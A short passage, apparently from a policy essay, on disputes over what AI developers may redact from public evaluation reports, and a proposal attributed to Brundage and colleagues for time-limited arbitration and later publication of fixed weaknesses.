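A developer that decides what to remove from the public version can label an embarrassing fact a trade secret, but an evaluator making that decision may miss a real danger that the developer's security staff would recognise. Brundage and colleagues would send such disputes to arbitration. The arbitrator would need technical advice and a short deadline, perhaps two weeks, and the disputed passage could stay out of the public version in the meantime. A passage removed because it described a weakness could be published once the developer had fixed the weakness or withdrawn the model.
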